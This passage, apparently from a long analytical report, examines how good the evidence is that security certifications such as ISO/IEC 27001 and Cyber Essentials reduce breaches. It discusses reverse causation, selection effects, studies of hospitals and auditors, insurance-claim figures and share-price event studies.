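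The UK government also asks which standards an organisation "adheres to", and a firm could answer yes without holding a current certificate. Answers change a lot between waves. In wave five, organisations were more likely to take up at least one of the main standards (31%) than to drop it (20%). Some certificates will have lapsed, but some respondents may have answered differently although nothing had changed. If many firms are in the wrong group, a real difference between certified and uncertified firms will look smaller than it is.

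### Firms that buy security after a breach

Reverse causation is also a problem for any survey that asks about security and incidents at the same time. A breach often leads a firm to improve its security, so firms with good security include many that have recently suffered a breach. A researcher may mistake this pattern for an effect of security on breaches.

In an invented example, a package of controls halves a firm's yearly risk of a breach from 20% to 10%. At the start of the year, 100 of 1,000 firms have the package. During the year, 10 of these firms and 180 of the other 900 suffer a breach. Half of those 180 firms then buy the package. At the end of the year, every firm reports in a survey which controls it has and whether it suffered a breach in the past 12 months.

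| | Firms with the package | Firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the end of the year | 190 | 810 |
| Suffered a breach during the year | 100 | 90 |
| Share that suffered a breach | 53% | 11% |

The package halves the risk, yet firms that have it are almost five times as likely to report a breach. Certificates can also appear to raise the risk if firms seek them after a breach to win back customers.

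Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour directly in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched each of 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with one that had not, in the same industry and with a similar number of employees. They used a commercial database to identify which security products each organisation had installed in 2018 and 2022.

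The researchers sorted the products by five functions from a NIST framework, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. In 2018, the attacked firms and the others both covered about 1.5 functions on average. By 2022, the attacked firms covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. To estimate the effect of an attack, the researchers subtracted the change among the other firms from the change among the attacked ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends shared by both groups, such as a general rise in security spending. The estimated effect was an increase of almost half a function, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2022 figures alone, firms with broader security appear to have suffered more attacks.

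In 2018, the firms that criminals later attacked owned an average of 2.43 security products, and the others owned 2.46. So owning more products did not predict which firms would avoid attack. However, the database may miss some products, and it doesn't record how well firms used them. Some firms in the comparison group may also have been attacked without disclosing it.

The British survey is consistent with the same explanation. Organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to have improved on all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next measurement, while minor incidents made no clear difference. This pattern would distort a study of serious breaches more than a study of minor ones.

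### The Israeli survey

One way to deal with reverse causation is to find something that led some firms to adopt controls before the incidents happened. Gandal, Moore and colleagues did this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, using a government survey of Israeli firms with more than ten employees. The survey was compulsory and excluded agriculture, finance, education and health. Of the 2,500 firms that received it, 2,020 replied between mid-2020 and early 2021.

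Each firm said which of 20 precautions it used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The researchers singled out six basic precautions, including strong passwords, two-factor authentication and prompt updates. They analysed the 993 firms that knew of a security directive the government published in June 2017. These firms used an average of 15 of the 20 precautions, and 46% had handled an attack.

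In an ordinary regression that adjusts for size, industry and internet use, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic precautions was associated with a 9.5-point higher chance. This could be because incidents lead organisations to add precautions, or because attractive targets both buy more security and draw more attacks.

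The researchers then used an instrumental variable, which affects the number of controls but has no other connection with incidents. Any difference in incidents associated with such a variable would have to come from the controls. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive. A firm that had done so was probably alert to the danger early and likely had its controls in place before the period the survey covered.

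| Share of firms that handled an attack | Fully implemented the directive | Did so partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one | 38% | 41% |

Firms with all six precautions had more incidents than other firms, whether or not they had implemented the directive. Firms that had implemented the directive had fewer incidents than those that had not, and the difference was larger among firms with all six precautions.

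With the instrument, the estimates changed sign. Each extra precaution reduced the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points, and having all six basic precautions reduced it by 38 points. Large firms that used cloud services and sold online were at greatest risk. Their estimated chance of an incident was 80% without all six and 42% with them.

That large reduction is calculated from a much smaller observed difference. After adjusting for the other characteristics, firms that had implemented the directive were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six precautions and about 6 points less likely to have had an incident. Attributing the whole 6-point difference to the extra 15% of firms with all six precautions gives a reduction of roughly 40 points for each such firm (6 divided by 15). The estimate is valid only if implementing the directive affected incidents through those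 precautions alone.

Gandal and colleagues consider this reasonable, but the directive was more than 140 pages long. An alert firm might also train its staff better or configure its systems more carefully, and the method would wrongly count the benefit as an effect of the precautions. The researchers acknowledge instead that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an earlier incident, and argue that this would make the true benefit larger than their estimate.

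The estimates are also imprecise. The p-value was 0.09, so they miss the usual 5% threshold unless one assumes in advance that precautions cannot do harm. The 95% confidence interval for the six basic precautions runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5.

Finally, the survey counted any attack that the firm's security staff had to deal with, whether or not it succeeded. In the 2022 version of the paper, Gandal and colleagues assumed that a "handled" attack had succeeded. The later version drops this assumption, although its abstract still describes the result as a lower likelihood "of being breached". Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study is therefore better evidence that alert firms have fewer attacks to deal with than that they lose less data.

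The survey also allows a rough comparison of firms that do and do not meet a standard. Of the firms that said they had fully implemented a government directive, a claim much like those made in a compliance questionnaire, 42% had an incident, compared with 49% of the others. If a "good" firm is one without an incident that year, the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so a buyer should have counted it in a firm's favour but given it little weight.

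### Hospitals and the meaningful-use programme

Much of the other evidence comes from American hospitals. They must report large breaches of patient data, and industry databases record what technology they use. In 2011, the US government began paying hospitals that could show "meaningful use" of electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital attested that it had met requirements that included reviewing its security risks. This is weaker assurance than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because the hospital made the declaration itself.

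Researchers compared breaches at hospitals that attested to the programme's first stage with breaches at similar hospitals that did not. The two groups may already have differed, so the researchers used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each hospital was to attest, given its characteristics, and pairs each attesting hospital with a non-attesting one that had a similar estimate. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how breaches changed in the two groups.

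The results depended on the kind of breach and on how much time had passed.

| Kind of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Internal and accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious | No link | No link |

Accidental breaches may have risen because staff were still learning new systems. A nurse unfamiliar with a records system can easily send a file to the wrong person, and such mistakes should become rarer with practice. Detection bias could also contribute, since a hospital that has just reviewed its risks may notice mistakes it used to miss. The lack of any link with malicious insiders is unsurprising, because an employee who sells patient records usually has permission to open them, and many security requirements are designed to keep out people without permission.

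Because difference-in-differences compares changes, it removes any lasting difference in security between the two groups. The study therefore estimates a treatment effect and can't show whether attesting hospitals were safer overall. Matching also can't account for changes that the data don't record, such as a new security chief.

Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, estimated the effects of adopting electronic health records and pursuing meaningful use separately. Adoption made a breach about 3.1 times as likely, mainly because accidental breaches increased. Pursuing meaningful use had no significant effect on breaches overall but made accidental ones about 1.8 times as likely. Both increases were greater at larger hospitals.

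Of the 397 breaches in the study's data from 2005 to 2012, 285 were accidental, such as the loss of a flash drive. A programme could therefore stop many hackers without greatly reducing the total number of breaches.

These results are compatible with the matched comparison, because pursuing the standard is different from meeting it. Only 30% of the hospitals pursuing meaningful use had attested by 2012. The data end that year, so they include the disruption of installing new systems but little of any later improvement. The overall estimate also depends heavily on the choice of instrumental variables, such as the share of hospitals in the same state that had adopted electronic records. Across different combinations, the estimated effect of pursuing meaningful use on all breaches ranged from 1.2 to 2.1 times the risk, and only the highest estimate was statistically significant.

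A certification scheme can reduce one kind of breach while the changes it requires increase another, and a single breach rate would hide this. A study that stopped after one year could also show no effect, or harm, from attestation if the benefits took longer to appear.

### Security for show

Some hospitals may adopt security measures mainly to satisfy outsiders. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues call this symbolic adoption and compare it to a burglar alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. They contrast it with substantive adoption, in which an organisation builds the measure into its daily work. A certificate can also be symbolic if a firm writes the policies an auditor wants to see and then ignores them.

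The study covered 938 breaches and about 80% of American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, with 5,882 hospitals in the final year. The researchers counted how many security technologies from a list each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, and did not look at certificates.

Hospitals with more of these technologies had more breaches. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. Reverse causation is an obvious possible explanation, particularly because the researchers averaged each hospital's technologies over all the years. A hospital that bought encryption in 2010 because of a breach in 2006 would therefore count as better protected at the time of the breach. But the results hardly changed when the researchers related technologies in one year to breaches in later years. They suggest that publicity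 about new security systems might attract hackers, or that hospitals with more security have more worth stealing. Better detection could also explain some of the association.

The researchers could not directly observe whether a hospital adopted security for show, so they inferred it with a growth mixture model. The model assumes that hospitals belong to two hidden groups whose breach risks follow different paths over time, and it uses breach records to estimate how likely each hospital is to belong to each group. Risk rose steeply in one group and levelled off after 2006 in the other. The researchers then checked which characteristics predicted membership. Hospitals in the group with rising risk were more often small, old, for-profit or religious, and less often teaching hospitals or members of large hospital systems. Their theory had led the researchers to expect most of these traits in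 hospitals that adopt security for show, so they called this group symbolic adopters.

This makes the main conclusion partly circular. The model put hospitals in the "symbolic" group because their breach records got worse, so the group's poor record can't be independent evidence that symbolic adoption is dangerous. The group also can't have included more than about one hospital in twenty, because its estimated yearly breach risk by 2013 was 38 percentage points above the other group's, yet only 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year.

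Another difficulty is that Angst and colleagues counted a breach in a hospital system as a breach at every hospital in it, because most hospitals shared a patient index with the rest of their system. Kwon and Johnson used the same sources without counting this way and found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, where Angst and colleagues found 515. Angst and colleagues' yearly total jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, which looks more like a few system-wide breaches than 202 separate failures. Counting one event many times makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as with the ROCA flaw in smartcards.

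Kwon and Johnson also reached a more favourable conclusion about security spending. According to Gandal and colleagues, Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested before suffering a breach were less likely to suffer one later than those that invested afterwards. We would expect this result if reverse causation explains much of the apparent harm.

Kwon and Johnson addressed compliance more directly in an earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013). They estimated two equations together, one for how compliance affects breaches and one for how breaches affect compliance, to avoid mistaking one effect for the other.

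Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations. It had no effect in hospitals with mature operations, but breaches there reduced compliance. Compliance here meant the hospital's own perception of its compliance, so the reduction may reflect well-run hospitals judging themselves more harshly after a breach.

These results and the Norwegian ones suggest that standards help most where security is weakest. A standard that requires hospitals to list their computers helps those without a list a lot, but only adds paperwork for those that already have a good one. If that is right, certification could be worth requiring from a weak supplier, even though it is little help in judging which of two strong suppliers is safer. But the evidence comes from one industry in each of two countries, and only the hospital study covered breaches.

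### Stricter auditors and their clients' breaches

Public companies must have their financial statements audited, and these audits now include tests of computer systems. To trust a company's sales figures, an auditor has to know who could have altered them, and so checks who has access to the database. A weak password that lets an employee falsify a sale might also let a thief copy customer records.

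Liu (2020), in *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?*, found that companies with better audits had fewer breaches. Simply comparing companies with better and worse audits would not show whether the audits prevented breaches, because companies that worry about breaches may also choose better auditors, which would be a selection effect. An ideal experiment would vary audit quality at random while keeping the company the same.

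The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects audit firms and examines how they test their clients' computer controls. Because it first inspected different auditors in different years, Liu could compare clients of auditors it had already inspected with clients of auditors still awaiting their first inspection. Clients were less likely to suffer a breach after their auditor was inspected.

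Auditors also learn from failures. If one client suffers a breach or has to correct its accounts, the auditor has a reason to examine its other clients more closely. Liu found that those other clients then had fewer breaches. They did not cause the first client's breach or correction, so it is less likely that they had simply become more careful at the same time.

The published version, *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025), uses a more specific measure, regulatory inspections that found fault with an auditor's work on computer systems. It also uses auditors' learning from clients' breaches. Clients whose auditors improved their testing of computer controls were significantly less likely to suffer a breach.

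For the dissertation, Liu also interviewed 36 people, including 11 partners in accounting firms, and surveyed people working in the industry. The interviews suggested that auditors tell companies about weaknesses in connected systems and give managers a reason to strengthen controls before the auditor arrives. In the survey, 77% of auditors thought that the tests helped protect personal data as well as financial data. Auditors have an obvious interest in that answer, so the breach records are better evidence. Liu also found larger reductions at companies with more integrated data systems, as one would expect if checks on financial data also protect other data.

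This study is some of the best evidence that outside checks can reduce breaches, but it concerns the quality of audits rather than whether a company holds a certificate. Every company in the study had to have an audit, so the study compared them by how carefully their auditors worked.

The same may be true of security certificates. Two suppliers can hold identical ISO/IEC 27001 certificates even if one's auditor tested who could open the customer database and the other's only read the access policy. If Liu's result applies to them, the supplier with the stricter auditor should have fewer breaches, and a study that grouped both as "certified" would find only the average effect. Liu's evidence is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, in which the same kind of audit became more accurate once somebody checked the auditors.

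The comparison has limits. Financial auditors face a regulator that inspects their work, and the companies they audit are large. As Liu notes, researchers can't observe companies' internal control procedures, and the study does not show that auditing is the best way to prevent breaches. A payroll company might get more protection by spending the same money on faster updates instead of a stricter audit.

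### A direct test from workplace safety

Researchers have done the missing study for OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it covered a management system, and private certifiers audited the companies that adopted it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel combined US government injury data with certifiers' records of which American workplaces held the certificate.

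Researchers found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that injuries fell after certification relative to similar workplaces that remained uncertified. The lower injury rates at certified workplaces thus reflected both a selection effect and a treatment effect.

The result makes it more plausible that a certificate for a management system can track real outcomes, but it doesn't settle whether security certificates do. Security differs from workplace safety because attackers search for the one precaution a company forgot, and because stolen data is easier to miss than an injury.

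A security version would need the date and scope of each certificate from the certifiers, including lapsed ones, and breach records for certified and uncertified firms over several years before and after certification. The dates matter because of reverse causation. For example, a firm that got its certificate three months after a breach should not count as certified at the time of the breach.

In the hospital data, about 2% of hospitals had a recorded breach in an average year. At that rate, the study would need about 17,000 certified and 17,000 uncertified firms for one year, or about 3,500 of each for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a fifth, to 1.6%. Few countries have that many ISO/IEC 27001 certificate holders. Cyber Essentials has more, and insurers that cover them already record which firms are certified and which make claims.

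## Insurance claims and figures from the schemes themselves

The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims than organisations without it. Certification may explain some or all of this gap, but the gap could also arise because low-risk firms are more likely to certify, or because certified firms hold a different kind of insurance. HITRUST and PECB also publish favourable figures about certificates they sell, and those figures have similar problems.

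### Where the 92% comes from

The figure has risen quickly. Certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC's) *Annual Review 2022* (2022). A year later, the NCSC put the difference at 80%. The 92% figure had appeared by September 2024, in the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) from IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC.

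*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the 92% figure to the provider of the free insurance bundled with certification. The American insurer AIG underwrites this cover. Insurers lose money if they misjudge who will claim, which is some reason to trust their records. But the bodies that publish the figure also promote the scheme, and they don't state how many policies or claims it is based on or which years it covers.

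The 80% figure comes from comparing the 2022 claims of certified organisations with those of others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the British technology ministry.

About 31,300 organisations gained or renewed a certificate in the year to February 2024, and 55% of the users surveyed for the evaluation had taken the free insurance, which suggests roughly 17,000 certified policyholders. Nobody has published a comparable number for uncertified firms, and the precision of the 92% figure depends heavily on that number.

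Suppose 34 of the 17,000 certified firms (0.2%) and 25 of 1,000 uncertified firms (2.5%) made a claim. The certified rate would then be 92% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. If the uncertified group had only 200 firms and five claims, the interval would be about 80% to 97%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between certified and uncertified firms, but it could explain the rise from 80% to 92%.

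The full rise from 60% to 92% is harder to explain as an improvement in the scheme. Certified firms' claim rate went from 40% of the rate for uncertified firms to 8%, a fivefold drop in about two years, yet Anne W writes that the basic set of controls has stayed the same since 2014. A change in the comparison group or in how the insurer counted claims seems more likely.

### "Certified" and "controls in place"

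Official sources differ on which organisations the 92% figure applies to. Anne W refers to organisations with certification, while the NCSC brochure and the government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, refer to organisations with the "controls in place". A firm can have all five controls without a certificate. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses reported having all five, although only 3.8% of small businesses and 0.2% of businesses with fewer than ten staff were certified.

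The comparison is probably between firms with and without certificates, although the "controls" wording makes it sound like a test of the controls themselves. An insurer that gives free cover to certificate holders knows who they are, but it would have to inspect its uncertified customers or rely on their answers to a questionnaire to find out which of them have the five controls.

Ministers have made stronger claims. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, the minister Clark cited the 92% figure and said that "we can now prove" the scheme improves security. *Cybercrime*, a parliamentary answer by Lloyd of Effra (2025), describes the scheme as "shown to reduce" the likelihood of a claim. Westminster Brief's *Improving cyber resilience* records that a government speaker in the House of Lords was still using the 80% figure in May 2025.

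The government has no incident records of its own to check these claims against. When a member of parliament asked how many organisations that reported incidents had already adopted Cyber Essentials, the minister, Narayan, replied in *Cybercrime* (2025) that the government does not hold that data, and then cited the 92% figure.

### Who gets the free insurance

A certified organisation qualifies for the free cover if it is based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, has a turnover below £20 million, has certified the whole organisation and opts in, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. The policy pays up to £25,000, with an excess of £1,000 on most claims. It does not cover money stolen electronically or through cyber fraud.

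These rules leave out the largest certificate holders, even though certificates issued in the year to June 2026 were equivalent to about 52% of large British employers and only 1.4% of micro firms, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). A hospital would learn little from the 92% figure about a payroll supplier with a turnover of £50 million, because a supplier that size can't get the free policy.

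Only certificate holders get the policy free, so uncertified firms with "the same policy" presumably bought it. A firm that pays for insurance often expects to need it, or has a customer who insists on it because the firm handles sensitive data. A certified two-person consultancy that ticks a box for free cover may have neither reason. The uncertified policyholders could therefore be riskier than uncertified firms in general, which would make certified firms look safer by comparison.

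Firms opting out of the free insurance could widen the gap. IASME explains that a firm can't claim on two policies and may decline the free one if it already has suitable cover. Firms that had already bought their own insurance are probably more exposed than average, and some of them will have left the certified group by declining the free policy.

Claims also undercount incidents. Insured organisations rarely claim even when they are eligible, partly because of concerns about cost, according to the trade publication Assured (2025). Someone who ticked a box to get cover months ago may not remember having a policy. A firm that pays a premium every year is more likely to remember, so the same incident could lead to a claim from one firm and not the other.

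### A tenfold gap from selection alone

Only 1.1% of applicants fail the assessment, according to the NCSC, although some of the others may have fixed problems to pass. Any large difference that existed before certification must therefore come mainly from who applies and who takes the insurance.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers two kinds of small firm. Low-risk firms have a few staff who work entirely in well-run cloud services, and 0.1% of them make a claim each year. High-risk firms run their own old servers and hold a lot of customer data, and 3% make a claim each year. Certification does not change either rate. Most certified policyholders are low-risk firms that took the free cover, while most uncertified ones are high-risk firms that bought a policy because they were worried.

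| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk firms | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| High-risk firms | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Claims from low-risk firms | 19 | 2 |
| Claims from high-risk firms | 30 | 240 |
| Share of all firms that claimed | 0.245% | 2.42% |

Certified firms make about 90% fewer claims per policy, although certification prevented none.

Selection alone can't produce a tenfold gap in claims between certified and uncertified firms unless some firms are more than ten times as likely to claim as others. The insurer could check whether its uncertified customers differ from one another that much. If they don't, part of the gap must come from something else.

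Several smaller effects could also combine to produce the difference in claim rates. Suppose certification halves the number of incidents, and certified firms claim for half as large a share of their incidents as uncertified firms do because they forget about the free policy. Selection would then have to account for only a roughly threefold difference to bring the certified claim rate down to 8% of the uncertified rate (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.08). The scheme would still be well worth having, but it would reduce incidents by 50%, not 92%.

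The insurer has not published the number of policies and claims in each group, broken down by turnover, industry and whether the firm paid for its cover. Those figures would make it possible to compare similar firms. Researchers could also study firms that AIG insured both before and after certification, although some of those may have certified because of an incident.

Firms that had to certify would provide a better test of whether certification itself reduces claims. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it. These firms should be more typical than those that certify because they care about security. If their claims fell after a contract required certification, and claims at similar firms without such contracts did not, certification would be the likely cause.

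A lottery would be better still. The government has paid for 554 small organisations in vulnerable sectors to get help with Cyber Essentials, according to the NCSC. In a future round, it could draw the places at random from a longer list of applicants and give unsuccessful applicants the same insurance. If 2% of uncertified firms made a claim each year, and certification itself cut that rate by the official figure of 92%, a trial with 550 firms in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect within a year.

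### Insurers' own accounts

Many insurers and brokers ask applicants about their security, so they could also compare individual controls with claims. They have a commercial interest in the results, because they sell insurance and often security services too.

Insurers' public statements are often much less specific. British cyber claims fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024, and an industry leader quoted in Insurance Times' *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year* credits better security. But claims were about a third higher than in the three years before. A national total also depends on how active criminals are and how many firms have insurance, so it can't show whether any one control or certificate helped.

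Insurers also care about some controls that Cyber Essentials leaves out. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked the government to align the scheme with insurers' standards, starting with backups (Narayan, 2026, *Cybersecurity*). Backups can reduce a ruinous ransomware loss to one too small to claim for, even though they don't keep attackers out. If certified firms keep better backups, they will make fewer large claims for a reason that isn't part of the certification requirements.

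### What the 2024 evaluation measured

The government's independent evaluation of Cyber Essentials, by Pye Tait Consulting, did not measure how often certified firms suffered attacks. The evaluators explained that attacks may be rare and that firms are often reluctant to disclose them. They considered following firms from before certification until at least a year afterwards, but chose to compare certified and uncertified firms because it was quicker.

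The survey covered 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Most of the results are opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. Certification companies sent the survey to their own customers, so satisfied customers may have been more likely to receive it and reply. Only 6% of the uncertified firms contacted by telephone took part.

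Uncertified firms were about as confident in their understanding of security as certified ones. The evaluators suggest that the uncertified firms were overconfident. That is plausible, but certified firms could be overconfident too, and without incident data nobody can tell which group judged itself more accurately.

One result suggests that certification itself has a small effect. Users rated from 1 to 10 how fully they would have put each of the five controls in place without certification, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If these answers are accurate, certification changed little for most firms, and much of the 92% must have another cause.

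The evaluators warn that users may have overestimated what they would have done without certification. One large company discovered while getting certified that it had 500 to 600 machines near or past the end of support, and an employee said nobody would otherwise have been watching them. Certification could therefore help a minority of firms a lot while barely changing the average firm. The studies of hospitals and Norwegian grid operators also found the largest benefits where security was weakest.

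Surveys of attacks show the opposite pattern to the insurance data. In earlier research that DSIT cites, 50% of Cyber Essentials users reported being targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Detection bias is one likely reason, since 64% of users in the newer survey thought certification helped them recognise a common attack. A large charity or similar body told the evaluators that it now recorded more incidents but fewer got through. Certified firms are also larger on average, which makes them more attractive targets.

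In the evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials reported meeting only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but firms had little reason to understate their security. A company can therefore have a certified management process and still lack basic protections on its machines.

### Suppliers required to certify

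When buyers require their suppliers to certify, they can see what happens to firms that might not have done so by choice. St James's Place, a large British financial company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the NCSC, the company's head of cyber security reported that incidents fell by around 80%.

This is better evidence about the effect of certification than the insurance figure, because St James's Place asked its whole network to certify. Detection bias would also tend to hide such a fall rather than create it. But the published account gives no incident counts or dates and has no comparison group. The company may have introduced other protections at the same time. It may also have acted after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

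Other buyers are less sure. Among users who answered the evaluation's question about their supply chain, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell. Only about one in five of those who gave a definite answer had therefore noticed a drop. On the day the evaluation came out, Clark nevertheless told an audience that organisations requiring certificates from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents".

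### The Lancaster test of the five controls

The government also cites a finding that the controls stop 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities. It comes from *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), a government-funded study at Lancaster University. Such, Vidler and colleagues randomly chose 200 publicly known flaws from 2013 and 2014 that an attacker could exploit remotely with easily available tools, then judged whether the five controls would stop an attack using each flaw.

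The researchers interviewed four small or medium-sized firms, modelled their networks, and worked out on paper which flaws applied and what the controls would do. They did not attack any networks. Two researchers checked each judgment independently.

| | All 200 flaws | 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 131 (66%) | 95 (69%) |
| Partly mitigated | 61 (31%) | 40 (29%) |
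| Not mitigated | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

The second column comes from *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. The 99% pools the results for the four firms and counts partly mitigated flaws as successes. An attacker could still use nearly all of the partly mitigated flaws until the software's maker released an update. The controls fully mitigated about two-thirds of all the flaws.

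The study also found that none of the flaws were mitigated without the controls, but this compares a firm that has all five controls with one that has none. Few firms have no protection. For example, one of the four firms already had firewall rules and encrypted remote access. The difference between a typical certified firm and a typical uncertified one should therefore be much smaller.

Such and colleagues also assumed that firms apply the controls almost perfectly and install every update promptly. Updates contributed more than any other control, so a firm that leaves its server unpatched for two months loses much of the benefit. This matters especially for basic Cyber Essentials, which includes no test of the firm's machines.

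The Lancaster study left out phishing, malicious employees and targeted attacks. If a bookkeeper types a password into a fake login page, the firm can suffer a serious breach that involves none of the 200 flaws. The results are good evidence that the Cyber Essentials controls address many common technical weaknesses. This makes it plausible that the scheme prevents some incidents, but the results can't be used to estimate any reduction in claims.

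### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST publishes a yearly breach rate for its certificate holders, and its 2025 Trust Report gave 0.59% for 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with the older American data, in which roughly 2% of hospitals had a recorded breach in an average year, because the two rates count different things.

HITRUST counts certified environments, meaning the systems within a certificate's scope. Suppose a company certifies one of its ten systems. If the company has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and a breach is equally likely to start in any of the ten systems, the certified system's chance is 0.5%. That is a tenth of the company's rate, although the certified system is no safer than the other nine.

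A fair comparison would need the breach rate of similar uncertified environments. No such rate exists, because an uncertified company has no certificate to define which systems to count, and breach registers list organisations rather than comparable sets of systems. To measure it, researchers would have to select uncertified systems of the same size and purpose and follow them for a year. They would also need to check the certified firms' own breach reports.

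HITRUST has also examined its competitor, SOC 2. *The Assurance Gap* checked 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms for protections that every HITRUST assessment requires. Of these reports, 77% listed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) as a control for remote access, 30% listed it for privileged accounts, and only 24% listed it for both. Just 5% listed a control requiring a filter for suspicious emails.

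HITRUST sells an alternative to SOC 2, so it had an interest in finding gaps, and it chose which protections to look for. A company may also use an email filter that its report doesn't mention. Even so, the counts show how much the reports differ. But all 103 used the carve-out method, so none covered subcontractors' controls.

### The missing ISO/IEC 27001 holders

PECB found no ISO/IEC 27001 holder among the organizations with the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015, and its certificate counts help explain why. It reports 22,349 certified companies worldwide in 2013 and another 1,623 in 2014, or just under 24,000 in total.

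Too few companies were certified for the absence of certificate holders from a list of 20 breached companies to be surprising. The absence would be statistically significant only if at least 14% of comparable companies were certified. Britain alone has about 10,900 organisations with 250 or more staff. If the world had only twenty times as many, and these large organisations held every certificate, about 11% of them would have been certified. The true share was probably much lower, because many smaller firms also hold certificates, although it may have been higher in some industries.

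PECB also reports that some uncertified companies were breached even though they had implemented the standard's requirements. It argues that nobody can know how well they had done so without an independent audit, but these companies are the closest thing in its paper to a test of the standard itself.

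## What buyers, investors and certified firms believe

Companies pay for certificates, customers ask for them, and some investors react to them. If people with money at stake treat certificates as informative, they may know something that breach records don't show. But buyers are slow to learn which certificates deserve trust, and companies can keep getting uninformative ones because contracts require them.

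### Share prices after certification

An event study compares how much a company's share price moved around the date of some news with how much it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Researchers call the difference the abnormal return. They average it over many companies so that unrelated news about individual companies mostly cancels out.

A subsidiary of the British outsourcing company Capita renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) calculated from past prices that Capita's shares should have risen by 0.04% that day. The shares rose by 0.79%, so the abnormal return was 0.75%.

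The researchers repeated this for 145 Cyber Essentials awards and renewals at large British companies and 76 ISO/IEC 27001 awards at listed companies in 24 countries. In *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (2019), Deane, Goldberg and colleagues studied 111 ISO/IEC 27001 certification announcements by US-listed companies.

| Study | Certificate | Events | Period | Average abnormal return |
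|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malliouris and Simpson | Cyber Essentials | 145 | Six days | +1.06% |
| Malliouris and Simpson | ISO/IEC 27001 | 74 (two lacked price data) | Six days | −1.17% |
| Deane and colleagues | ISO/IEC 27001 | 111 | Two days | +0.72% |

All three averages are statistically significant, but the Cyber Essentials result depends on a few large gains. The median return was 0.20%, and the average fell to 0.30% when the researchers capped the most extreme values. About 54% of the returns were positive, a share that chance could easily produce. The fall after ISO/IEC 27001 awards was more consistent, with negative returns in 70% of cases.

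The two studies therefore disagree about the direction of the effect for ISO/IEC 27001. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that markets may differ, since only nine of the 76 awards they studied went to American companies. Investors may also have worried about the cost of meeting the standard, or suspected an undisclosed breach, because companies often invest in security after one.

The choice of dates could matter too. Deane and colleagues used the dates of public announcements and dropped 13 cases that coincided with other important news. Companies may be more likely to issue a press release when they expect investors to welcome it. Malliouris and Simpson took their dates from certificate directories, which few investors may have been watching.

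Smaller studies found no significant reaction. According to Mirtsch and colleagues, Tejay and Shoraka studied 32 American companies, and Hsu and colleagues compared 25 certified companies in Europe and the United States with similar uncertified ones. Samples this small could easily miss an effect of 0.72%, because share prices often move by several per cent for unrelated reasons. Together, the studies don't establish whether investors welcome an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

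### Sales or safety

Investors may buy shares in newly certified companies because they expect more sales, so even a reliable rise in share prices wouldn't show that they expect fewer breaches. Suppliers need Cyber Essentials to bid for many British government contracts. Recruitment and defence companies were the most common in the British sample, which also included G4S, a company that ran prisons for the government and depended heavily on its contracts. G4S's shares rose an average of 2.08% more than expected around its certification dates.

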